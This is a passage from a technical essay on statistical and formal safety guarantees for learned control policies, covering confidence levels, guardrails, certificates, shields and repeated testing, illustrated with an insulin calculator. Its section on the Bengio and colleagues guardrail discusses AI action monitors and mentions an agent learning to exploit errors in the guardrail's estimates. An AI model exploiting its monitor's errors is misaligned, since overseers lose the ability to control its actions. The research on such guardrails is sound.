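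The runs that return a policy are not a relevant subset in Buehler's sense, because in an environment where every candidate is safe, the statement is also true on those runs, and a player who bet against it would lose. Cousins discusses a similar case, in which some physicists had modified the upper limit so that it was always right for one or more values of μ. This was enough to satisfy Buehler's criterion, but Cousins thought the underlying problem remained for the other values. Likewise, some environments have no unsafe candidates, but that does not help a patient whose old settings were already the best.

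An older result is even closer to the patient's situation. Researchers comparing several groups often test first whether the group averages differ, and compute confidence intervals for the differences only if the test detects one. According to Casella, Richard Olshen proved in 1973 that for a standard set of such intervals, devised by Henry Scheffé, coverage in the cases that pass the test is never above the nominal level.

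Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, argue that a confidence level can apply to the interval in hand when nobody could use the same data to offer a better betting price. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, no better price is possible if the confidence comes from the full likelihood, which uses all the information in the data about a single unknown quantity. The confidence levels in safety tests rarely come from the full likelihood. Hoeffding's inequality, for instance, uses only the average and range of the returns and assumes no model that would supply a likelihood.

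### The frequentist reply

A follower of Neyman can accept all these calculations and still defend the 5%, because the hospital chose the algorithm for its error rate and gets that rate. Anyone who wants a different probability for a particular calculator has to say which set of runs it belongs to. The patient's run belongs to several: all the hospital's runs, those that returned a policy, those that returned a policy from a log under 60 days, and those that passed by a narrow margin. Each set has its own frequency of unsafe policies, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the *reference class* problem. Narrowing the class doesn't resolve it, because a class that fixes the entire log contains only one policy, which is either safe or not.

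Casella, crediting the statistician Debabrata Basu, similarly notes that one can always find a subset of outcomes on which a procedure does badly, but this may not be a meaningful criticism if it makes no sense to base inference on that subset. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) argues that because such subsets are so common, the confidence level set before seeing the data can approximate the one warranted afterward when a fuller analysis is not worth the effort.

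A Seldonian guarantee still holds under some further conditioning. The held-out test is valid for every log length and every candidate, so the error rate is at most 5% among patients with 60-day logs and also among runs that proposed these exact settings. But the bound may not hold after conditioning on the test's result, for example by looking only at runs that returned a policy. Yet that class seems defensible, because the algorithm's design defines it before anyone sees data, and only the patients in these runs have to decide whether to use a new calculator.

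Jack Kiefer tried in the 1970s to build this sort of conditioning into frequentist theory. In *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures* (Kiefer, 1976), the statistician divides the possible outcomes into classes and reports how often decisions are correct within the class that occurred. The stated confidence can then be high when the data are clear and low when they are not. In *Conditional Confidence Statements and Confidence Estimators*, Brown (1977) stresses that the statistician must fix the classes in advance and report the bad ones as well as the good. He gives an example with two measurements and the usual 90% interval for an average. The statistician can promise at least 93.3% if the average is small compared with the spread, but must then promise only 80% otherwise. The promised level averages between 80% and 86.7%, depending on the true values, which is below the original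 90%.

Separating NSF from returned policies gives a harsher result for the safety guarantee. The conditional confidence is 100% for NSF but zero for a returned policy, because that confidence has to hold in every environment, including those where all the candidates are unsafe. A positive figure requires some assumption about which environments the hospital will face. Kiefer's programme did not produce a general solution to such problems, and Cousins wrote in 2011 that it seemed "not to have converged".

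### A probability that this policy is safe

Bayesian statistics makes that assumption openly, as a prior distribution over environments. The posterior probability that a policy is safe then applies to the policy in hand. If the only evidence is that the candidate passed, the calculation is short:

odds that the policy is safe = prior odds × (w / δ)

If w = 0.5 and an unsafe candidate passes 5% of the time, passing multiplies the odds that the candidate is safe by 10. A doctor who thought the candidate had a 10% chance of being safe should now think 53%, which matches the hospital's result. A doctor who started at 50% should move to 91%, and one who started at 1% should move to 9%. A full posterior would also use how well the candidate did on the test, since passing easily is stronger evidence of safety than barely passing.

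If the hospital has records of how earlier calculators performed, it can base the prior on them. Without such records, the prior is a judgement, and people with different priors can reach very different conclusions from the same log.

Casella describes the theoretical trade-off. A player in Buehler's game cannot exploit posteriors from a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), but these posteriors generally do not maintain a frequentist guarantee. For example, suppose an algorithm returns a candidate when its posterior probability of being safe is at least 95%. Let z be the candidate's estimated improvement divided by its standard error. For simplicity, assume a safe candidate has a true improvement of 2 standard errors and an unsafe one is very slightly worse than the old policy.

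| Prior probability that the candidate is safe | z needed | Unsafe candidate passes | Safe candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.57 | 0.02% | 6% |
| 90% | 1.37 | 8.5% | 73% |
| 99% | 0.17 | 43% | 97% |
| Test at δ = 0.05, no prior | 1.64 | 5% | 64% |

With a 99% prior that a candidate is safe, the algorithm returns an unsafe candidate on 43% of logs. This is reasonable if 99% of candidates really are safe, because very few returned policies will be unsafe. But a patient whose candidates are all unsafe gets little protection. A wrong prior does the most damage when it is strong and the log is short.

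Casella would like both kinds of validity. He suggests stating a confidence level that comes from a posterior and requiring, where possible, that whatever the true value of the unknown quantity, the stated level is on average no higher than the true frequency of correct statements. This requirement would be hard to verify for a policy that an algorithm selected from thousands of possible settings.

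### Bounding the harm from one action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayesian reasoning to single actions instead of whole policies. It proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI system acts and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The guardrail keeps a posterior over many theories of how the world works. Since the true theory might currently look improbable, the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

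Suppose an insulin pump is considering a correction dose, and three theories about the patient remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the dose causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin clears quickly | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Insulin clears slowly | 0.25 | 1% |
| Earlier doses are still active | 0.05 | 20% |

The posterior-weighted average is 1.3%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the dose at a 5% threshold. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded and the estimated harm is 1%. With α = 0.01, it is kept, the estimated harm is 20%, and the guardrail blocks the dose.

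Their theorem shows that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not increase on average as data arrive, so the probability that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior therefore stays above δ times the prior, which is enough to keep the true theory among the plausible ones. In the example, if the three theories began with equal probability and δ is 0.05, α has to be below about 0.017, so the guardrail must include the third theory among the plausible ones.

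This result allows the data to depend on earlier actions, as they do when an agent is learning. Bengio and colleagues have a second result for independent data from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts and uses the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, that theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations required.

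The first theorem bounds the harm from a particular action in a particular situation, which is more specific than any Seldonian constraint. But its 1 − δ is again a probability over the data the guardrail might have received. If the guardrail blocks every action on most data streams, its error rate on the remaining streams could be much higher than δ, by the same δ/r calculation.

The assumptions are also demanding. The true theory has to be on the list with a positive prior probability, and the guardrail has to compute the posterior. With a million equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, α would have to be below 0.00000005, so a theory could remain under consideration with almost no support. Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data while the recording works, so the data cannot show which of them the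 agent should avoid until the recording fails.

An experiment tested the guardrails on a small problem with ten actions, where an agent seeks high rewards but "dies" if a reward exceeds a limit. The true theory was one of up to 1,024 candidates. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the harm probability of actions whose true probability was 50%. Guardrails with intermediate values of α performed about as well as one that used the posterior average.

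In the experiment, the agent still died often with a guardrail that used the true theory when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of death. Small risks add up quickly, and an agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die in 93% of episodes. The limit per action therefore has to be far stricter than the limit the user wants for the whole run.

The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include excessive caution, the amount of computation posteriors require, and the possibility that an agent learns to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates. In 2025, Bengio and a partly overlapping group proposed a larger system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

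### Reducing the unsafe share

The hospital can lower the 47% without a prior. The most obvious way is to choose a smaller δ, but a stricter test also rejects more safe policies. The table continues the example of 1,000 runs with 900 unsafe candidates, using normally distributed estimates:

| δ | Test data | Unsafe policies returned, at most | Safe policies returned | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
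| 0.05 | Original | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 0.005 | Original | 4.5 | 18 | 20% |
| 0.001 | Original | 0.9 | 7 | 11% |
| 0.05 | Four times as much | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.005 | Four times as much | 4.5 | 76 | 6% |

Neither a smaller δ nor more data is enough alone. With the original data, 11% of the policies that pass the strictest test are still unsafe, and the test helps only seven or eight patients. With more data at δ = 0.05, nearly all the safe policies pass, but unsafe policies at the threshold pass as often as before. Combining a smaller δ with more data lowers the unsafe share to 6% and helps more patients than the original test did.

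Another option is to apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all 1,000 patients' tests at once, which controls the unsafe share directly. Testing only one candidate per run, as Thomas and colleagues did in 2015, limits the chance of error in each run but not the unsafe share across runs. With independent tests and a false discovery rate of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would return only a handful of calculators from the original data and about 77 from four times as much. On average, at most 5% of the returned calculators would be unsafe. This is much closer to what a patient wants to know, though it is still an average over the patients who get new calculators. The method also requires many runs at about the same time, and whether one patient's candidate passes depends on the other patients' results.

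The hospital can also collect fresh data on each calculator that passed and test it again. If the second test has the same δ and w as the first, about 2 of the 45 unsafe calculators and 25 of the 50 safe ones pass again, and the unsafe share falls to 8%. Data from running the calculator itself need no importance weights, so the second test may pass safe calculators more often. If it passes 95% of them, the unsafe share falls below 5%, but patients have to use the calculators while the hospital collects the data. The hospital should not pool the new data with the old, because it used the old data to select these calculators.

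## What does it take to certify one particular policy?

A second test uses fresh data to check a single, fixed calculator. If the calculator passes, the hospital has a *statistical certificate*, which is valid however the calculator was found. The alternative is a *proof* that the calculator is safe in a mathematical model of the patient. A proof can cover situations too rare to appear in any trial, but it applies only to the model.

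### Fresh runs of a frozen policy

Suppose a clinic wants evidence that a calculator causes a severe episode on at most one day in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of N independent days without an episode would be below 0.999ᴺ. The clinic therefore chooses N large enough to make this number at most δ, runs the calculator for N days, and issues a certificate only if there are no episodes. For a general limit ε on the failure rate, the requirement is

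(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or approximately N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, state this rule as a theorem, together with a version that allows some failures. With no failures allowed, the test needs the following numbers of runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
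| Above 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, because each run without a failure cuts the chance of a false certificate by the same proportion. Going from 95% to 99.9999% makes a false certificate 50,000 times rarer but takes only 4.6 times as many runs. Certifying a low failure rate takes many runs because rare failures are easy to miss. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a failure, so 1,000 runs are rarely enough to distinguish it from a perfect one. Even the 2,995 runs would take one patient more than eight years, which is why most certificates of this kind come from simulators.

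The test can continue after a failure. The Clopper–Pearson method computes an exact upper bound on the failure probability from any number of failures, and with one failure the clinic would need about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995. But the clinic must choose the number of runs in advance, because extending the test until the bound is low enough gives an unsafe policy several chances to pass.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to policies that a company buys without being able to see how they work. At 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5%. An episode counts as a failure if the policy exceeds its safety budget or does not complete the task, because a policy could otherwise avoid every violation by ending each episode immediately. *CORE-RL* also adds noise to the policy's observations and actions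 and computes a bound for each noise level, to show the conditions in which the policy is reliable. Each bound has its own chance of error, so a buyer who relies on all of them together needs a smaller δ for each one.

The calculation requires independent episodes. GS and colleagues reset the simulator and draw new noise for each episode, but a patient's days are not independent. An infection can disturb blood sugar for a week, so 2,995 consecutive days contain less information than 2,995 independent ones.

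### What the confidence level still means

A statistical certificate is about one policy, but its confidence level describes the testing procedure. The share of certified policies that are unsafe therefore still depends on how many unsafe policies the hospital tests.

Requiring higher confidence makes this much less of a problem and takes relatively few extra runs. Suppose 900 of the hospital's 1,000 candidates have failure rates just above 0.001 and the other 100 have a rate of 0.0001. With 13,809 runs each, the test would pass, on average, 0.0009 unsafe candidates and about 25 safe ones. Almost every certified policy would be safe, even though most candidates were not. The test would also reject about 75 safe policies, because it allows no failures and a policy usually can't pass unless its failure rate is far below the limit.

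### Searching until a policy passes

*SMC-ES*, from July 2026, combines this kind of test with a search for a policy. The algorithm optimises a neural network on a small set of scenarios, then runs it on new random ones. A failure is a run that breaks a safety rule or earns less than a declared minimum. If the test finds failures, the algorithm adds those scenarios to the set and searches again. Otherwise it returns the policy, with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a failure.

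The method worked on several simulated robots. For Humanoid, a two-legged robot that is difficult to control, the certified minimum return was 12,240, higher than the best average return among ten standard algorithms, which was 11,888. On a four-legged robot it did worse, with a certified minimum of 6,505 against a best average of 10,133. The same test, applied only to safety, rejected 19 of 25 publicly available policies trained with standard methods. The certified Humanoid policy took about 10,900 processor-hours, spread over as many as 1,000 processors, while the standard algorithms took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor.

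The certificate in *SMC-ES* allows the Humanoid robot to fall in up to 1% of scenarios. This is weaker than the paper's claims that its policies are "formally verified" and that the robot never falls from any starting position.

The correctness proof also covers only one round of testing, although the algorithm may need many. With δ = 1% in each of ten rounds, the chance of certifying an unsafe policy could approach 10%. Starting with δ = 0.5% and halving it after every round would keep the total chance below 1%, and would raise the number of clean runs needed in round ten only from 459 to about 1,150. The experiments were probably strict enough already, because they required well over 1,000 clean runs in a row, and a policy that fails more than 1% of the time would pass that test less than 0.005% of the time.

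### Extending a certificate to a new policy

A statistical certificate lapses when anyone changes the policy. Cloete and colleagues try to preserve part of it. "SPoRt" stands for Safe Policy Ratio, and the method requires that the new policy never make an action more than α times as likely as the tested policy does. Over T steps, any trajectory that ends in harm is then at most αᵀ times as likely as before, so

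failure rate of the new policy ≤ ε · αᵀ

This is again the largest possible importance weight, which here bounds a policy's risk before its first run. At every step, the method replaces the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones within the limit, so the bound also holds during training.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting a hazard. Cloete and colleagues made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited each run to 21 steps, because the bound on the failure rate grows quickly with T. They ran the original policy about 10,000 times and used the version of the rule that allows some failures. This gave a bound of 0.9% on the policy's failure rate, with 99.99999% confidence.

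| Ratio α | Bound on the new policy's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 1.05 | 2.5% |
| 1.12 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 98% |

At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal only about 2% faster. The bound is also very loose. Cloete and colleagues ran each new policy 1,000 times and obtained upper bounds of about 2.5% throughout this range, so for any α above about 1.05, a fresh test gives a tighter bound than the formula. The formula is useful mainly when even the first few runs of an untested policy would be dangerous.

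### Checking a finite model

Testing a policy on fresh runs becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence takes about three billion runs without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests proving that a program is correct on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the unproved inputs occur once in a million runs, it is enough to certify a failure rate of 0.001 among them, which takes about 3,000 such runs on those inputs.

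*Probabilistic model checking* can sometimes certify a policy on its own. It requires a finite list of states and the probability of each transition. Once the policy is fixed, every state has some probability of eventually leading to an unsafe state, and these probabilities satisfy a set of equations.

Suppose an insulin model has four states. A patient with normal blood sugar finishes the day safely with probability 0.90 and develops low blood sugar with probability 0.10. From low blood sugar, the patient has a severe episode with probability 0.05, returns to normal with probability 0.75, and finishes the day safely with probability 0.20. If x is the risk of a severe episode from normal and y the risk from low, then

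x = 0.10y
y = 0.05 + 0.75x

The solution is y = 5.4% and x = 0.54%. This is the exact risk in the model, including days when blood sugar falls and recovers several times.

With many states, software usually solves the equations by repeated substitution. Starting from x = y = 0, successive estimates of x are 0, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.5375%. These approach the answer from below, so stopping early would make the policy look safer than it is. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses a version that also computes an upper bound and narrows the gap between the two.

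The number of states limits this approach. Three measurements with 50 levels each give 125,000 combinations, and ten measurements with ten levels each give ten billion.

### Barriers and supermartingales

A robot's position or a patient's glucose varies continuously, so the states cannot be checked one by one. One can instead use a *certificate function*, a single formula that assigns a number to every state.

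For systems without randomness, the usual choice is a *barrier certificate*, a function of the system's state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives the conditions in a general form. In the simplest case, there is a level c such that the function is at most c in every starting state and above c in every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where it is at most c to one where it is above c. The function therefore stays at or below c, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

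Random systems rarely allow such a strict rule, since an unlucky step might lead anywhere. The condition is instead that the function falls *on average*. A quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value is a *supermartingale*. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a function V with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
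- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Everywhere else, except in the goal, V falls on average.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/β. V starts at 1 or less and never rises on average before the system becomes unsafe or reaches the goal, so its expected value at that point is also at most 1. If the system becomes unsafe with probability p, those runs contribute at least pβ to that expected value. No other run contributes a negative amount, so pβ ≤ 1. Because V must keep falling on average until the system becomes unsafe or reaches the goal, one of the two must eventually happen. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

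The insulin model has a certificate with β = 120:

| State | V | Average V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (start) | 1 | 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 |
| Low | 8 | 0.05 × 120 + 0.75 × 1 = 6.75 |
| Severe episode (unsafe) | 120 | |
| End of day (goal) | 0 | |

V falls on average from both normal and low, so the risk of a severe episode is at most 1/120, or 0.83%. The exact risk was 0.54%, and a better choice of V would give that figure. Anyone can check this certificate with two lines of arithmetic, without solving the equations or knowing where the numbers came from.

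### How large a system can a certificate cover?

For a continuous system, researchers often use a neural network as V. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which one program proposes a network, another searches for states that violate the conditions, and the first uses those states to guide its next proposal. Because the check has to cover infinitely many states, Kong and colleagues divide the space into cells and use interval arithmetic to compute bounds on V that hold throughout each cell. If the bounds satisfy the conditions in every cell, the conditions hold at every point. If the bounds for a cell are too loose to decide, the algorithm splits the cell.

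Kong and colleagues build this check into training, so that the network adjusts until no cell shows a possible violation. They required a probability of at least 95% of reaching the goal safely. The results for one family of random systems show how quickly the work grows with the number of variables:

| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
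| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together. Training them for a three-variable model of a tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight took about 23 hours.

For ten variables, they checked a million random states instead of every cell. This took a minute and a half and showed, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold in all but about 0.013% of the state space. This does not prove safety, because the 1 − 1/β bound requires the conditions to hold everywhere, and most trajectories could pass through even a small region where they fail.

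Alavi and colleagues certified much larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method requires *monotone* dynamics, in which raising any variable or input now can never lower a variable later. For example, more cars on one road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. The method also requires that raising variables in an unsafe state never makes it safe. A barrier certificate can then be monotone too, and checking selected points on the boundaries of cells covers everything inside them. Under further assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the examples with thousands of variables depend on this special structure, so they are not evidence that a general neural controller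 of that size can be certified.

### The same choice in compilers

Software engineers face a similar choice with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A mistake in the compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program. One solution is to prove that the compiler translates every program correctly, as Xavier Leroy and colleagues did for CompCert, a compiler for the language C. The proof takes a lot of work and may have to be revised when the compiler changes.

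The alternative is to check each translation. In *translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced in 1998, a separate program compares every compiled program with its source. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code* in the same decade. The supplier of a program must attach a proof that it is safe, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof.

Neither kind of checking requires trusting the program that generated the code. Even if that program is full of errors or was written by an attacker, the worst it can do is produce something the checker rejects. Only the checker has to be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. The checker may reject some correct programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous, like returning No Solution Found.

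Training a neural controller is like running an untrusted compiler, in that the output can be checked without proving that the process is always correct. Kong and colleagues don't need to prove that their training algorithm always produces safe policies, because an invalid V fails the interval check no matter what went wrong in training. An algorithm that returns only policies with valid certificates never returns one that is unsafe in the model, so checking individual policies also gives a guarantee on the learning procedure, with δ = 0.

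A statistical test is a weaker checker than a sound proof checker because it sometimes accepts an unsafe policy. If a search submits enough unsafe candidates, one will eventually pass, so the repeated rounds in *SMC-ES* need a correction. The protection from a sound proof checker does not depend on how many candidates the search submits.

The comparison is limited because the written rules of two languages define a compiler's correctness. Nobody has written such rules for a patient's body, so a proof about a calculator has to start from somebody's model of it.

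### Shields

Certifying a policy again after every change is inconvenient while it is still learning. A *shield* avoids this by restricting which actions any policy can take. The proof is about the shield, so the policy can be a neural network of any size.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a shield to keep the total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below a chosen limit p. They first use model checking to find the lowest achievable risk from each state. The agent carries a risk budget that starts at p. With each action, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the current one, and no state's budget can be lower than the lowest risk achievable from there.

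In the insulin model, suppose the usual dose leads from normal to low blood sugar with probability 0.10, and a larger dose does so with probability 0.30. Once blood sugar is low, the lowest achievable risk is 5.4%. If the day's risk budget is 1%, the shield forbids always taking the larger dose, because that would use 0.30 × 5.4% = 1.6%. It allows choosing between the two doses at random, with up to a 42% chance of the larger one. If blood sugar then becomes low, the remaining budget permits only the safest actions for the rest of the day.

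The proof is essentially the supermartingale argument. An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so its budget must also be 1. The budget never rises on average, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget p. This holds for any policy that chooses its actions from the current state and budget, including a badly trained one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated tasks, with models of 81 to more than 100,000 states and risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training and afterwards. It also earned more reward than two standard methods for constrained learning, though it learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent in two tasks that required crossing a bridge over lava. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. Its safety model left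 out the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent.

The shield needs the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that assuming these are known is a strong assumption. A shield for an insulin pump, for example, would have to predict how each dose affects the particular patient. If its model leaves out exercise, it may allow a dose that is dangerous after a long run, whichever policy proposed it.

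### When the model comes from data

Suppose the insulin model's severe-episode probability of 0.05 was estimated from a log of 400 periods of low blood sugar, 20 of which became severe. The certificate with β = 120 is a valid proof that the risk is at most 0.83% if the probability is 0.05. If the true probability is 0.08, V rises on average from 8 in the low state to 10.35, and the true risk is 0.86%, which exceeds that limit.

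The clinic can allow for this by using an upper confidence bound. With 20 severe episodes in 400, the 95% upper bound is about 7.2%. If the other probabilities are known, model checking then gives a limit of 0.78% on the day's risk. Model checking proves that this limit follows from the 7.2% bound, but the limit holds only with 95% confidence because the bound does.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen use a log to build a set of plausible models, with an interval for every transition probability. The set includes the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. They then compute each action's risk under the worst-case probabilities within the intervals. A shield permits an action only if the agent could still reach its target while keeping the risk of failure below a threshold θ, assuming it acts as safely as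 possible afterwards. They add this shield to SPIBB, the algorithm that copies the baseline policy where data are scarce. They also apply it to the baseline itself, which SPIBB assumes to be safe.

The models had between 26 and about 118,000 states, δ was 0.1, and θ was 0.2 in three tasks and 0.01 in the largest. Across 1,000 repetitions, shielding helped most when logs were short. In the largest task, another version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

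The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest because the shield checks each action separately, without counting the risks already taken. If it allows any dose with a 2% risk, a policy that gives such a dose at every meal has a 35% chance of causing harm over a week of 21 meals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' risk budget prevents this because each risk taken reduces the remaining budget.

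Narrow intervals also require a lot of data. In the task with 50 states and about 800 transitions, an action seen 100 times in a given state has a margin of 0.22 on either side of each estimated probability. With margins that wide, every action may fail to meet the threshold, and the algorithm then permits those that come closest. The good results with short logs may therefore come more from this cautious fallback than from the guarantee, which assumes that some action always meets the threshold.

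Galesloot and colleagues build the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, so the 90% again describes the procedure across random logs, although they state their theorem as if that figure applied to the particular log in hand. If this log's intervals contain the true model, every action the shield permits meets the threshold in the real environment. If they don't, the proof may not apply to any real patient.

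## What happens to the guarantee when the procedure is run again and again?

A clinic that has installed a better calculator will keep collecting data and eventually want to improve the calculator again. Each round of search and testing brings another chance of installing a harmful one. If each round has at most a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year of monthly rounds can be much higher than 5%.

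### Daedalus

Thomas designed an algorithm for repeated improvement in 2015 and named it Daedalus, after the craftsman in Greek myth who urged his son Icarus to be careful. Daedalus keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial one. Each round has four steps:

1. It runs the policy on the list with the best predicted performance and collects a fixed number of new trajectories.
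2. It adds a fifth of them to a search set and the rest to a test set.
3. It uses the search set to choose a candidate and the test set to check it against the minimum performance ρ₋, as in the single-round algorithm.
4. If the candidate passes and its predicted performance is the best so far, it joins the list, and the algorithm empties the test set.

The procedure must empty the test set after a candidate passes, because the pass changes which policy runs next. That policy's data goes into the search set and affects the choice of the next candidate. If the old test trajectories were kept, they would be used to test a policy they had influenced.

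A variant, Daedalus2, never empties the test set, so its tests use more data each round. Thomas recommends this variant, although its exact guarantee lasts only until the first change of policy. The old test data affect the next candidate by determining whether earlier candidates passed. Daedalus2 also uses them, together with the search data, to choose the accepted policy with the best predicted performance to run next. Thomas expects the resulting bias to be small and to matter much less than how conservative the exact bounds are. That seems reasonable for a few rounds. But in the worst case, each pass-or-fail result alone can double the number of candidates the algorithm might propose next, and so double the limit on the error.

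In the experiments, Daedalus2 tended to do better than a single round with the same number of trajectories, because data from an improved policy are more informative about even better policies. With hundreds of trajectories, it found nearly optimal policies for a small grid and for Mountain Car.

### The erratum

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most min{1, 2δ}. After a reader, Dohyun Kim, noticed the mistake, Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. The thesis already had the correct formula.

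With δ = 0.05, the printed formula would have limited the probability of an error to 10% no matter how many rounds the algorithm ran. The correct limit is 50% after 10 rounds and 100% after 20, so a clinic that updated its calculator every week would have no guarantee left after five months.

The correct limit comes from Boole's inequality and may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which for δ = 0.05 is 40% after 10 rounds and 64% after 20. The erratum leaves open whether this formula holds for Daedalus, whose rounds share a search set. The formula holds if every round tests its candidate only on new trajectories, because the failure probability is then at most δ whatever happened before. Daedalus does not quite meet this condition, since it keeps its test data after a rejection. Both limits approach 100% as the number of rounds grows.

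The limit of δ still applies to each round separately. If Daedalus runs for 100 rounds, the chance that the last one adds a bad policy is at most 5%. But the calculator a patient is using may come from any earlier round.

### Dividing the error among rounds

A clinic that knows the number of rounds in advance can divide δ equally among them, as it would among several candidates tested at once. If it doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can use a smaller δ each time. A common choice for round k is

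δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. Halving δ every round also works but becomes expensive sooner. The table shows Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 new trajectories per round, with returns between 0 and 1, no reweighting, and a total δ of 0.05:

| Round | δₖ | Margin with δₖ | Margin if δ halves every round |
|---|---|---|---|
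| 1 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0.000076 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 0.080 | 0.190 |

A single test at δ = 0.05 has a margin of 0.039. To get the same margin in round 100, the clinic would need about 4.2 times as many trajectories in that round. This is a modest increase for a guarantee that holds however many rounds the clinic runs.

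These schedules rely on Boole's inequality, so the tests need not be independent. But each test must be valid on its own, so a smaller δ does not correct the bias that comes from reusing test data in Daedalus2.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The clinic might also test one candidate repeatedly as data arrive and stop as soon as it passes. An ordinary 5% test is not valid when used this way, because each repeat gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass.

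An *anytime-valid* test remains valid however often the clinic looks. One version keeps a score that grows when the candidate does well. Suppose a calculator is acceptable only if more than 90% of days are free of hypoglycaemia. The score starts at 1, and the clinic multiplies it by 1.05 after each harmless day and by 0.55 after each bad one. If exactly 90% of days are harmless, the average multiplier is

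0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

With fewer harmless days it is below 1. An unacceptable calculator's score is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the calculator passes if its score reaches 20, and the clinic can check every day for as long as it likes.

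A calculator with no bad days passes after 62 days, and one bad day delays this to day 75. If the clinic had instead fixed the length of the test in advance, 29 harmless days in a row would have been enough. With more extreme multipliers of 1.1 and 0.1, a calculator with no bad days would pass after 32 days, but one bad day would delay that by 25 days.

For other returns X, the multiplier is 1 + λ(X − ρ₋), where λ is between 0 and 1/ρ₋. This also works with reweighted returns from a log, because the score needs no upper limit on X.

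The clinic must choose the candidate before the scored days begin. Each new candidate needs a new score and its own share of the total error. With the schedule above, the tenth candidate would have to reach a score of about 3,290.

### Drift from one policy to the next

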